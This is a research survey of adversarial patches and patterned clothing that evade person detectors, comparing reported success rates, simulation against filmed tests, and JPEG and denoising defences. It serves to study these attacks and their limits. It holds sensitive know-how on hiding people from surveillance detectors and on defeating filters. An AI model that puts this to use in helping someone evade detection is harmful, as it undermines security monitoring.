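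According to *AdvReal*, simpler methods of modeling fabric, including a 3D version of the spline, break up the pattern at tight folds and stretch it in ways that real cloth cannot stretch. Its own method estimates where a garment is under most stress, typically near the joints, and places the control points there. It then adds random wrinkles and limits how far each part of the cloth can move. An earlier group filmed a person in a checkerboard T-shirt and used the distorted squares to work out how the cloth had moved.

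In 3D rendering, the designer wraps the pattern around a digital model of a clothed body and produces pictures of it from many angles and distances. This accounts for the curve of the chest, the sides that disappear from view and the shrinking of distant figures, which a flat overlay handles badly. To optimise the pattern, software must also trace the detector's score back through the rendered picture to the pattern. Athalye and colleagues showed that this is possible because, for a fixed pose, each pixel of a simple rendering is a weighted sum of pattern pixels plus a constant, so software can calculate how much each part of the pattern contributed.

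A rendered figure can still look pasted onto its background. *AdvReal* therefore adjusts the figure's brightness and contrast to match the surrounding photograph.

Zhang and colleagues added position jittering, which shifts the whole pattern by a small random amount across the digital garment at each step. Tailors don't cut cloth exactly to the plan, and people's bodies differ, so a motif meant for the middle of the chest may end up slightly to one side. In simulation, such shifts weakened all their patterns, especially those optimised without jittering.

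### Two tests of what printing costs

Liang, Li and Huang's defence locates patches by the unusually strong influence of their pixels on the "person" class. They then adjusted existing patches to evade it. An adjusted patch worked in the image file but failed when printed. The adjustment had introduced very fine texture that the printer and camera could not reproduce, and printed patches were on average 30 levels out of 255 darker than their files. When the researchers simulated blur and dimming while adjusting the patch, the printed version worked. They give a single example, which shows a cause of failure but not how common it is.

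Shrestha and colleagues tested whether printing can only weaken an attack. They optimised two decals under identical settings, except that one used evenly spaced screen colours and the other used colours measured from their printer. They repeated each optimisation three times and subtracted the success rate of an ordinary decal of the same size.

Restricting the decal to measured colours made it more effective on three of the six conventional segmentation models, by 12.0, 4.1 and 0.5 percentage points. On the other three, the difference was within the variation between runs. The screen colours were more effective by about 12 points on a segmentation model that takes text prompts, and by 1 to 2 points on two of the four object detectors. Shrestha and colleagues say the restriction acts partly as a regulariser, a constraint that improves a result by keeping the optimisation from relying on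 details that don't carry over to new cases.

Shrestha and colleagues tested eleven more decals and found no support for the obvious explanation, that a printer's smaller, duller palette would push the optimisation towards simple, robust shapes. A palette as vivid as the screen colours worked about as well as the measured one, and varying the number of colours from 3 to 32 produced no trend. But three palettes with the same number of colours and similar lightness and vividness, differing mainly in hue, had success rates between 3.5% and 13.6%. The choice of printable colours clearly mattered, but the reason is still unknown.

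The result does not mean that physical limits help attackers overall, because both decals in the comparison already had limits on fine detail, smoothness and design. In a separate test on one segmentation model, imposing all the limits together cut a smaller decal's success rate from 4.2% to 0.1%. The effect on object detectors was slight, with no detector's failure rate rising more than 2.6 percentage points above the rate with the ordinary decal.

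The study has other limits, which its authors acknowledge. They used one simulator and only three test vehicles, and they ran each palette experiment once, on one model. The decals were flat, so the results provide little evidence about cloth. For the physical test, they photographed printed decals on two die-cast toy vehicles from almost directly above. An object detector found the vehicle both with and without the decal in all 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights. With so few trials, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 13.3%, above the 12.1% they expected from simulation. The test therefore cannot show whether printing and photographing weakened the attack. The only physical success came at the closest camera position, which was below the simulated range and had only two usable photographs.

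## How well patterned clothing has hidden people in tests

Since 2019, researchers have filmed people carrying or wearing printed patterns and counted how often detectors missed them. Each well-known design addressed a weakness of an earlier one. The reported rate of evasion has risen from 57% of frames for a T-shirt to 86% for a full outfit, but researchers usually filmed people only two to four metres from the camera.

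### Cardboard and T-shirts

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a 40 × 40 cm pattern for a person to hold in front of the body to hide from YOLOv2, a detector from 2017. When they pasted the pattern digitally onto pedestrians in photographs from the standard Inria dataset, the detector's average precision (AP) fell to 25.5%. A square of random noise lowered it only to 94.0%. At a confidence threshold of 0.4, the detector found 26.5% of the people with the pattern and 87.1% of those with the noise, so covering the torso explains only a small part of the effect.

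They also filmed people holding a printed copy but published no success rate for it. The print seemed to work well as long as the holder kept it in the right position. Position mattered because the optimisation had placed the patch only at the centre of the body. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

A shirt keeps the pattern in place, but it folds. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), by Kaidi Xu and colleagues, accounted for folds using the film of a checkerboard shirt mentioned earlier. Against YOLOv2, their shirt succeeded in 74% of digital tests and 57% of filmed frames, averaged over indoor, outdoor and unfamiliar settings. Against Faster R-CNN, it succeeded in 61% and 47%. They also re-optimised the cardboard pattern on their own images and printed it on a shirt at the same size, but it succeeded in only 18% of filmed frames against YOLOv2.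 Folds probably account for much of the difference. Movement also affects success rates. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports rates against YOLOv2 of up to 100% for people standing still and 77% for people moving.

In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), Wu, Lim and colleagues optimised patterns against single detectors and against several at once, then measured how well the patterns transferred to other detectors, datasets and classes of object. They tested printed posters as well as clothing, including sweatshirts. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), they also systematically measured success under complex distortions of the fabric.

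### Patterns that cover the whole garment

A camera to one side of the wearer sees only part of a patch on the chest. Hu, Huang and colleagues measured this weakness digitally in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022). With the whole cardboard pattern in view, YOLOv2's AP was 35.2%. When they covered a fabric with copies of the pattern and cut pieces from it at random, AP rose to 82.7%, because most pieces contained fragments of several copies. They designed AdvTexture, a repeating texture, so that any piece of it should work, and random pieces gave an AP of 36.2%.

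A tailor made the fabric into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Three people aged 21 to 26 wore them and turned slowly in front of a camera two metres away, once indoors and once outdoors. Hu and colleagues took 32 frames from each of a garment's six videos, 192 frames in all. They calculated the attack success rate at nine confidence thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported the mean.

Against YOLOv2, the mean attack success rate was 89.3% for the dress, 77.1% for the T-shirt and 28.7% for the skirt, compared with 9.2% for clothing in random colours. The attack worked better when more fabric was visible. It succeeded almost every time when the wearer faced towards or away from the camera, but less often from the side or at longer distances.

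Versions made for other detectors had mean rates of 70.1% on YOLOv3, 93.0% on Faster R-CNN and 85.5% on Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN. The first two figures call for caution because the researchers halved the size of the images before giving them to YOLOv3, and the Faster R-CNN result depends on an IoU threshold of 0.5. AdvTexture did far worse against Faster R-CNN under the looser rules in the *VFACamou* test.

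Hu and colleagues also filmed clothes with the cardboard and T-shirt patterns, which they copied from the original papers. Both patterns had some effect when the wearer faced the camera, but YOLOv2's AP was still 99.5% for the cardboard pattern and 100% for the T-shirt pattern. This is another case where AP did not reflect a fall in confidence.

Several of the same researchers then tried to make the clothing less conspicuous. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) introduced AdvCaT, a camouflage pattern for a T-shirt and trousers. The researchers divided the fabric into irregular coloured regions around a set of points, then used software to move the points and strengthen the attack. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) takes a similar approach with fixed woodland, urban and desert colours and reports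 lower detection by several modern detectors. Other groups' tests of AdvCaT have given very different results, as described below.

### Designs since late 2025

Earlier designers optimised their patterns on separate images, although a person walking past a camera appears in many consecutive frames. The sequence-level clothing of November 2025, a shirt, trousers and a hat, was meant to hide the wearer throughout a walk. Its designers filmed each version of the outfit in 48 clips of about three seconds, with the camera 2.5 to 3 metres high and the wearer starting three metres away. They counted a frame as a success against YOLOv3 if no box had both a confidence of at least 0.3 and an IoU of at least 0.1, a stricter overlap rule than most.

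| Version filmed | Frames in which the attack worked | Clips with the wearer hidden throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Full outfit | 86.2% | 19 of 48 |
| Without the hat | 61.7% | 6 of 48 |
| Optimised on separate frames | 71.3% | 2 of 48 |
| Optimised without realistic cloth movement | 56.6% | 1 of 48 |

*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* says the hat had a large effect because the head is a strong cue for detectors. Even the full outfit failed at some point in 29 of the 48 clips. A passer-by is often in view for more than three seconds, so the outfit would probably fail at some point for most wearers.

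Other designers make patches that look like ordinary pictures. In *Diff-NAT* (2026), Yan, Zou and colleagues started with an image generator's picture of a dog, then used optimisation to change both the subject and the details. Patches made for the YOLOv2 detector lowered its average precision (AP) to 4.4%, compared with 9.7% for the best earlier naturalistic method, but left Faster R-CNN's AP at 42.0%.

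To test how natural the patches looked, the researchers asked 45 people to pick the four most natural from a set of adversarial patches. Their best patch received 34 votes, a good result against other adversarial patches, but the survey did not measure whether people would notice the patch on a shirt. For the physical test, the researchers presented example photographs of volunteers with 40 cm prints but reported no success rate. The newest detector in the study was YOLOv4, from 2020.

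*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, August 2026) builds a camouflage pattern from small tiles with matching edges, and optimises both the tiles and their arrangement. In simulated scenes, clothing with this pattern hid people from the YOLOv5 detector in 97.5% of images, compared with 73.6% for AdvCaT and 12.8% for random camouflage.

Much of AdvTiles' advantage over patches comes from covering the whole outfit. When Wang and colleagues repeated older patterns across all the clothing, AdvTexture's success rate rose from 39.1% to 96.9%, and that of *AdvReal*'s pattern rose from 72.5% to 97.2%. AdvTiles is therefore hardly stronger than these patterns at equal coverage, and its main improvement is that it looks like camouflage.

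They also made the clothes and filmed them alongside AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage. AdvTiles succeeded in more than 90% of cases from most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The main paper does not state how many wearers or frames this test included.

### Simulation and film

Many of the highest success rates come from digital images of people, so it matters how realistic those images are. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, tested this with road signs. They took 14,651 signs in street photographs and estimated the perspective and lighting of each one, so that software could draw a patch on it to match. For the lighting, they changed each colour value P to

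αP + β

where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and a sign in shade has α = 0.4 and β = 0.1. Black then becomes 0.1 and white becomes 0.5, so the patch keeps only 40% of its contrast. Pasting the patch without this step leaves it much bolder than a real print would be.

They compared this with a common shortcut, in which software pastes an idealised drawing of a sign and its patch at a random place in a photograph. The small patch in the table is a 25 cm square, and the large one is two 25 × 51 cm rectangles.

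| Detector | Small patch, simple rendering | Small patch, realistic rendering | Large patch, simple rendering | Large patch, realistic rendering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

Simple rendering roughly doubled the small patch's success rate and poorly predicted which kinds of sign were easiest to attack. Leaving out only the lighting adjustment raised the success rate by 14 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF. Lighting mattered more than perspective. Kurakin and colleagues had found that changes in brightness and contrast made few attacks fail, but they applied moderate changes to whole images, whereas a full-contrast patch on a shaded sign stands out from its surroundings.

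Signs are rigid and flat, so these numbers do not carry over directly to clothes. The gap was much smaller for the large patches, and a patterned outfit covers even more of its wearer. On the other hand, cloth folds, which adds a source of error that signs do not have. The studies that tested the same clothing in simulation and on film do show a loss:

| Clothing | Detector | Simulated | Filmed |
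|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt by Kaidi Xu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% |
| T-shirt by Kaidi Xu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% |
| Sequence-level outfit, frames | YOLOv3 | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| Sequence-level outfit, frames | Deformable DETR | 91.1% | 62.8% |
| Sequence-level outfit, whole clips | YOLOv3 | 73.6% | 39.6% |

The drop in single-frame success against YOLOv3 was fairly small, but it cut the rate of complete concealment nearly in half. A few extra failures can do this when they are spread over many clips.

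More elaborate simulations can give very different results for the same design. AdvCaT succeeded in 0% of *AdvReal*'s simulated images against YOLOv2, 40.8% of frames in the sequence-level study against YOLOv3, and 73.6% of images in the AdvTiles study against YOLOv5. The studies differed in detector, camera positions, digital bodies and the size of the person in the image, so a design's success rate means little without a description of the simulator. *AdvReal* suggests that AdvCaT depends on fine texture that disappears at longer distances, and that its natural look might even help the detector recognise a person.

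A simulation can also be harder for a patch than a filmed test. In *AdvReal*'s rendered scenes, with people at random angles one to four metres away, the T-SEA patch succeeded in 50.7% of images against YOLOv5. On film, the same method succeeded in 81% to 94% of cases in good light. Whether a simulation overstates or understates an attack's success therefore depends on whether its conditions are easier or harder than those on film.

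### Distance, wearers and unfamiliar detectors

Distance is the clearest weakness of older patterns. *AdvReal* compared several of them on long-sleeved tops and trousers, with six copies of each patch on the top and eight on the trousers. The researchers ran YOLOv5 on about 37 pictures taken at each distance. NatPatch, in the table below, is a naturalistic patch from 2021.

| Pattern, in good light | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m |
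|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard pattern by Thys and colleagues | 81% | 35% | 27% |
| T-shirt pattern by Kaidi Xu and colleagues | 81% | 73% | 8% |
| NatPatch | 65% | 14% | 0% |
| AdvTexture | 97% | 82% | 21% |
| T-SEA | 84% | 94% | 81% |
| *AdvReal*, made for YOLOv2 | 81% | 93% | 97% |

AdvTexture had a 97% success rate at two metres, but that figure alone doesn't show how well such clothing works at other distances. The newest pattern still worked well at four metres in good light, but in poor light its success rate fell from 94% at three metres to 34% at four. The rate for a version made for YOLOv3 rose from 53% at two metres to 92% at four. The tests used few pictures and gave no figures for people in ordinary clothes at the same distances, so it is hard to know how much of this comes from the patterns.

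Four metres is still close for CCTV. Wang and colleagues simulated distances of up to nine metres, and AdvTiles' success rate fell from 95.9% of images at three metres to 60.8% at nine. The rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2% over the same range, presumably because the detector misses more small figures of any kind. The advantage from optimisation therefore shrank from 79 percentage points to 29. AdvCaT succeeded in 29.1% of images at nine metres, slightly less than random camouflage.

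Frames from one video show the same person, clothes and room, so the 192 frames per AdvTexture garment provide much less independent evidence than frames of 192 different people would. Hingun and colleagues argue that physical tests of patches are generally too small for statistical conclusions, and that differences in printers, lighting and distance prevent comparison between papers. Recent clothing studies have more clips and camera angles, but not clearly more wearers than the three in 2022. The sequence-level paper, for example, does not state how many people wore its outfit.

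The overlap rule can also inflate the attack success rate (ASR). In simulation, *AdvReal*'s pattern for Faster R-CNN had an ASR of 99.6% at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, and *AdvReal* describes this as nearly complete suppression of the detector's output. At a threshold of 0.1, the ASR was 6.7%, so in nearly all the apparent successes the detector still drew a box on the person, but the box fit badly.

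Recent papers do the most to answer the objection that attackers knew which detector they faced and chose an old one. In *AdvReal*'s simulated tests against YOLOv12, a detector from 2025, the cardboard, T-shirt and AdvTexture patterns succeeded in 16% to 20% of images, while random noise succeeded in 5%. *AdvReal*'s own pattern, made for YOLOv2, succeeded in 70.1%. The paper's abstract calls the 70.1% a physical result, but it comes from the digital tests. AdvTiles clothing made for YOLOv8 succeeded in 63.2% of simulated images against YOLO26.

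There is less filmed evidence on transfer between detectors. The sequence-level outfit, made for YOLOv3, succeeded in 84.1% of filmed frames against YOLOv8, released in 2023, and in 62.8% against Deformable DETR. Deformable DETR uses a transformer design that differs more from YOLOv3. An attacker who does not know the detector can therefore hide in most frames at close range, although the success rate depends on which detector the operator uses.

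## What JPEG compression and denoising remove from an image

Between 2016 and 2018, several groups tested JPEG compression and denoising as preprocessing defences against bounded perturbations, and most reported large gains. Every such filter discards some of the information in an image and works only if the attack is in the information it discards.

### JPEG, step by step

JPEG makes files smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice. The software first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. It then usually averages the colour values over squares of 2 × 2 pixels. This averaging removes any colour pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next, however strong it is.

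Next, the software divides each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and subtracts 128 from each value, so that mid-grey becomes zero. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) then describes the block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns, from a uniform tone to something close to a checkerboard. The standard from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, defines the amount of each pattern, its coefficient, as

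S(v, u) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σ s(y, x) · cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] · cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

Here s(y, x) is the value in row y and column x, and the sum runs over all 64 positions. The numbers u and v, each from 0 to 7, set how fine the wave is across and down the block. C is 1/√2 if its index is 0, and otherwise 1.

The transform itself loses nothing, because the decoder can reverse it. The software then divides each coefficient by a step size Q from a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number:

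Sq(v, u) = round( S(v, u) / Q(v, u) )

To open the image, the decoder multiplies each whole number by its step and reverses the transform. Apart from the coarser colour, JPEG loses information through rounding. With a step of 99, every coefficient between −49 and 49 rounds to zero.

The JPEG standard leaves the choice of step sizes open. An annex to ISO/IEC (1993) gives one example table for brightness and one for colour, both based on what viewers can notice. Common software uses these tables unchanged at quality 50 and halves the steps at quality 75. The steps generally grow as the waves get finer, and they grow faster in the colour table.

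### A worked example at quality 50

If every pixel in a block has a brightness of 144, subtracting 128 leaves 16 everywhere. The uniform pattern then has a coefficient of 128, and the other 63 patterns have coefficients of zero. The step for the uniform pattern is 16, and 128 divided by 16 is exactly 8, so the block returns unchanged.

A wave added to the block has a coefficient of 32 if it moves the brightest and darkest pixels about 8 levels from 144, and 400 if it moves them about 96 levels. The table shows what happens to each wave at the finest frequency, where the step is 99, and at a coarse frequency, where the step is 12 and the wave completes only half a cycle across the block.

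| Wave | Coefficient | Step | Coefficient ÷ step | Rounded | Restored coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels, finest | 32 | 99 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 levels, coarse | 32 | 12 | 2.67 | 3 | 36 |
| 96 levels, finest | 400 | 99 | 4.04 | 4 | 396 |
| 96 levels, coarse | 400 | 12 | 33.33 | 33 | 396 |

JPEG compression removes only the wave that is both small and fine. The small coarse wave becomes slightly stronger, and the large waves lose about 1% of their height. In a flat block, a wave disappears if its coefficient is less than half the quantization step. This limit corresponds to a height of about 12 levels at the finest frequency, but less than 2 levels at the coarse one.

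A bounded perturbation usually combines many waves. If it moves every pixel up or down by 8 levels roughly at random, it spreads over all 64 coefficients, each typically about 8 in size. Rounding removes a coefficient of 8 wherever the step is above 16, as it is for 53 of the 64 entries in the brightness table.

JPEG's effect on textured blocks is less predictable because the perturbation adds to existing coefficients. Suppose the original image has a coefficient of 40 at the finest frequency, which would round to zero. Adding 32 makes it 72, which rounds to one step and returns as 99, so JPEG has turned a change of 32 into a change of 99. Compression also keeps more fine detail in real photographs than one would expect from the flat block. Fardin and colleagues found that 56.5% of the energy at high frequencies survived compression at quality 50, compared with at least 95% at low frequencies.

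### Filters that smooth or round

A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, giving nearer pixels more weight. A small version uses a 3 × 3 window with weights of 4/16 for the centre, 2/16 for each pixel beside it and 1/16 for each corner. On a checkerboard of single-pixel squares, the light and dark squares cancel exactly, whether they differ by 8 levels or 200. The filter therefore removes fine patterns of any strength, while JPEG keeps the strong ones. Broad areas keep their values except near their edges, where the filter blurs the outlines that a classifier or detector needs.

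A median filter sorts the values in a window around each pixel and replaces the pixel with the middle value. If one pixel in a flat area is far too bright, its value sorts to the end of the list and the filter removes it. A straight edge survives because most of the window lies on the same side as its centre. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) therefore recommends this filter against attacks that change a few pixels by a lot. Some fine detail also survives. In a checkerboard of single pixels, five of the nine pixels in a 3 × 3 window have the centre's colour, so the pattern passes through unchanged.

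The bilateral filter is also designed to smooth an image without blurring edges. It averages neighbouring pixels like a Gaussian filter, but gives less weight to those whose values differ from the centre pixel's. With a tolerance of 20 levels, a neighbour that differs by 8 levels keeps about 92% of its weight, while one that differs by 150 keeps practically none. The filter therefore flattens faint texture and preserves strong contrasts.

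Total variation minimisation takes TV, the smoothness penalty that patch designers use, and applies it to the whole incoming image x, looking for the image z that minimises

½ · Σ (z − x)² + λ · TV(z)

The first part keeps z close to x, and λ sets how strongly the second part smooths it. In a single long row of pixels with λ = 10, a bump one pixel wide loses about 20 levels, so a bump of 8 levels disappears and one of 96 shrinks to about 76. A bump ten pixels wide loses only about 2 levels. Like JPEG, this method removes detail that is both faint and fine, but it doesn't divide the image into blocks, and it must solve an optimisation problem for every image.

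Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel's value to one of a few allowed levels, regardless of the surrounding pixels. With 3 bits there are eight levels, roughly 36 apart. Pixels at 140 and 148 both become 146, which removes a perturbation of 8. But a pixel at 125 becomes 109 and one at 133 becomes 146, so the same perturbation grows to about 36.

### JPEG against bounded perturbations, 2016–2018

Image classifiers learn almost entirely from JPEG files. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) reasoned that an adversarial perturbation probably moves a picture away from anything JPEG would produce, so compressing the picture again might move it back. They used a one-step method to attack the OverFeat classifier, which was 58% accurate on the original images, and compressed the attacked images at quality 75.

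| Largest change per pixel (ε) | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

They also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would help. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the attacked image instead. Accuracy fell to 7%, so the benefit depended on where JPEG made its changes.

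Even the largest of these perturbations was barely visible, and Dziugaite and colleagues called JPEG compression "far from a solution". They did not know why it reversed the small perturbations, but the arithmetic above suggests that rounding is part of the reason. At quality 75 every brightness step is at least 5, so in flat areas noise of 1 level, with coefficients of about 1, rounds to zero, while noise of 10 levels often does not.

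Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues were more optimistic about JPEG in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017). They proposed retraining classifiers on compressed images so that JPEG damage would reduce their accuracy less. They trained nine versions of a classifier, each on a different JPEG quality from 20 to 100, and had each version classify the image at all nine qualities, for a total of 81 votes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a one-step attack cut accuracy from 82.9% to 29.0%, and voting raised it to 79.6%. On German traffic signs, voting raised accuracy under attack from 41.0% to 73.4%, well short of the original 97.8%. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly on both sets.

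They also found that lowering the JPEG quality at first made the attacks succeed less often, but lowering it further increased errors again, probably because of JPEG's own distortions.

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) next presented *SHIELD*, a system that compresses each 8 × 8 block at a quality picked at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, then has four retrained classifiers vote on the label. They compared it with ordinary JPEG and two classical filters on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard set with 1,000 classes. In the table, DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest change needed to alter the label. The other two attacks changed each pixel by at most 4 levels.

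| Defence | No attack | DeepFool | Multi-step attack | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 9.8% | 7.5% | 18.4% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 74.8% | 74.4% | 55.2% | 45.1% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.3% | 71.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% |
| Median, 3 × 3 | 71.1% | 70.4% | 60.1% | 51.1% |
| Median, 5 × 5 | 58.5% | 58.1% | 53.6% | 49.7% |
| Total variation, strongest setting | 69.1% | 68.7% | 62.4% | 53.6% |
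| SHIELD | 72.1% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 59.3% |

Accuracy appears to recover completely in the DeepFool column, but DeepFool's perturbations were more than 25 times smaller than those of the other two attacks. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already noted of a similar attack that changing the image as little as possible makes the attack impressive but also lets a simple filter undo it. Against the one-step attack, no defence brought accuracy within 16 percentage points of its original level.

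The first column shows how much accuracy each filter loses when there is no attack. JPEG at quality 90 lost less than 1 point, quality 20 lost nearly 8, and the larger median filter lost 17. An operator would have to filter every frame and accept this loss even though the great majority contain no attack. JPEG compression took under two minutes for all 50,000 images, which was at least 14 times faster than the median filter and 22 times faster than total variation.

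Some of the damage comes from JPEG's blocks, whose borders fall in the same places in every picture. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018) compares JPEG with JPEG2000, which transforms the image without dividing it into these blocks. A multi-step attack with ε = 15 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1.6%. At the strongest compression the software allowed, accuracy recovered to 22.9% with JPEG and 51.1% with JPEG2000. Light JPEG compression raised it only to 3.1%, so the good results at quality 90 in the SHIELD tests do not carry over to larger perturbations.

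### Adding randomness

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared JPEG compression at quality 75 and reduction to 3-bit colour with three more elaborate methods. One averages the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops. Another discards half the pixels at random and fills the gaps by total variation minimisation. The third, image quilting, rebuilds the image from 5 × 5 pixel pieces, using the closest matches from a set of a million clean pieces.

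The classifier was 76% accurate on clean images, and the attacks fooled it nearly every time. It classified 40–60% of attacked images correctly with random crops, and 30–40% with total variation denoising or quilting. Retraining the classifier on filtered images helped much more, and quilting then defended against 80–90% of the attacks.

That last figure assumes an attacker who has only the original classifier. Guo and colleagues then tested an attacker who had the retrained classifier but not the filter. JPEG and bit-depth reduction became weak defences, but with the three methods that use more randomness, the classifier still labelled up to about half of the attacked images correctly. These retrained classifiers were 65–70% accurate on clean images, a loss of 6 to 11 percentage points.

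### Denoisers that learn

A learned denoiser is a neural network trained on pairs of clean and attacked images. It learns from these examples what to remove, so its designers don't have to specify whether an attack is fine, faint or isolated. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) uses a network that reduces the image to coarse features and then builds them back up to full size, with side connections that carry fine detail across. The network estimates the perturbation, and the software subtracts that estimate from the image.

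Liao and colleagues first trained their denoiser to make each pixel match the clean original. Against perturbations of 16 levels computed using the classifier it was protecting, the denoiser cut the average pixel error by more than 60%, but accuracy did not improve. Against perturbations of the same size computed using another classifier, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 55.7%. They traced the error through the protected classifier and found that its layers progressively amplified the remaining error. By the last layers, the disturbance was nearly as large as it would have been without denoising.

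Their second version ignored pixels and trained to make the classifier's final scores match those for the clean image.

| Defence | Clean images | Attack on this classifier, ε = 4 | Attack on this classifier, ε = 16 | Attack made on another classifier, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Trained to match pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Trained to match scores | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

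This was the best trade-off so far, lowering accuracy on clean images by only half a percentage point. A related version won the defence contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, ahead of 106 other teams. The denoiser's cleaned images actually contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. Liao and colleagues concluded that the network removes part of the attack and adds a perturbation of its own that pushes the classifier towards the right answer. However, the denoiser had trained on the same kinds of attack used in these tests, and Liao and colleagues expected its ability to depend on that training set.

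### The attacker in these tests

In all of these experiments, the attacker optimised the perturbation without the filter in place. Liao and colleagues called some of their attacks "white-box", but admitted in a footnote that the proper word was "oblivious", because the attacker knew the classifier but not the denoiser.

Guo and colleagues expected their best filters to resist an informed attacker as well. Rounding blocks the usual calculation of how each pixel affects the model's score, because a tiny change in a coefficient usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. Randomness forces the attacker to find an attack that works on many versions of the image at once. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists their filters as examples of gradient obfuscation, which hides from the attacker which changes to the image would strengthen the attack, without necessarily correcting the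 model's weakness. According to the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a neural network that imitates such a filter can make the calculation possible again.

Adaptive attacks of this kind later overturned most of the claims from 2016 to 2018. When Fardin and colleagues included JPEG compression in their optimisation, the perturbation moved from the finest frequencies to coarser ones, where JPEG's quantisation steps are small. They reported that 91.3% of the perturbation survived compression in a test on four images.

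## Why patches survive compression and denoising, and when they do not

The usual explanation of why JPEG compression and denoising fail against patches rests on five claims:

1. These filters remove detail that is both small in amplitude and fine.
2. A patch is large in amplitude and, if printed, partly coarse.
3. Its designer optimised it to survive blur, noise and resizing.
4. The camera has usually compressed the footage before the detector receives it, so compressing it again changes little.
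5. An attacker who knows the filter can optimise the patch through it.

Each claim is true in some settings, but together they do not show that these filters are always useless against patches. In several tests, a simple filter undid much of a patch's effect when the attacker had not prepared for the filter. The outcome depends on the patch's amplitude, its coarseness, its size in pixels, the conditions its designer trained it for, and whether the attacker has adapted it to the filter.

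### Filters differ in what they remove

Naseer and colleagues compared filters on the LaVAN patches described earlier, optimising each patch for one image and one position. They passed all 50,000 images through each filter and measured the accuracy of Inception v3, then repeated the test with larger patches.

| Filter | No patch | Patch covering 2% of the image | Patch covering 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
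| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.4% | 18.1% | 2.1% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.0% | 45.0% | 22.0% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 60.3% | 53.1% | 43.6% |
| Median, 3 × 3 | 70.6% | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| Gaussian, window of 5 | 61.8% | 59.5% | 55.3% |
| Bilateral, window of 5 | 65.7% | 61.5% | 55.6% |
| Total variation, strongest setting | 70.2% | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Reduction to 3 bits | 72.8% | 13.4% | 1.3% |

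The median filter, JPEG at quality 30 and total variation minimisation all left accuracy on clean images at about 70%. A 2% patch reduced accuracy to 64% with the median filter, 45% with JPEG and 14% with total variation minimisation.

This order fits how the filters work. Total variation minimisation and bit-depth reduction leave large differences mostly intact, while median and Gaussian filters remove isolated speckle no matter how strong it is. The claim that filters remove only what is small and fine is therefore fairly accurate for JPEG and total variation minimisation, but wrong for ordinary smoothing.

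The bilateral filter seems to be an exception. It should preserve strong contrasts, but it did about as well as the Gaussian filter. Naseer and colleagues list its window size but not its tolerance. With a wide tolerance, a bilateral filter behaves much like a Gaussian one, which may explain the result.

At JPEG quality 10, accuracy with the 2% patch rose to 53%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 76% to 60%. Compression alone lowered accuracy by 16 points, more than the further 7 points lost to the patch.

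Naseer and colleagues also tested the type of patch that Brown and colleagues designed. They collected 1,000 images in which a patch covering about 10% of the picture made the classifier label the image a toaster with at least 90% confidence, so accuracy on these images started at zero. It rose to 49% with median filtering, 45% with JPEG compression at quality 30, and 1% with total variation minimisation. Reducing the bit depth to 3 bits had no effect.

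JPEG compression thus worked better against the toaster patch than against the 4% LaVAN patch, even though the toaster patch was larger. A pattern that must work on many images can't fit any one of them as closely as a pattern made for a single image, which may make it easier to disrupt. But the two sets of images differ, and Naseer and colleagues do not give the classifier's accuracy on the 1,000 images without the patch.

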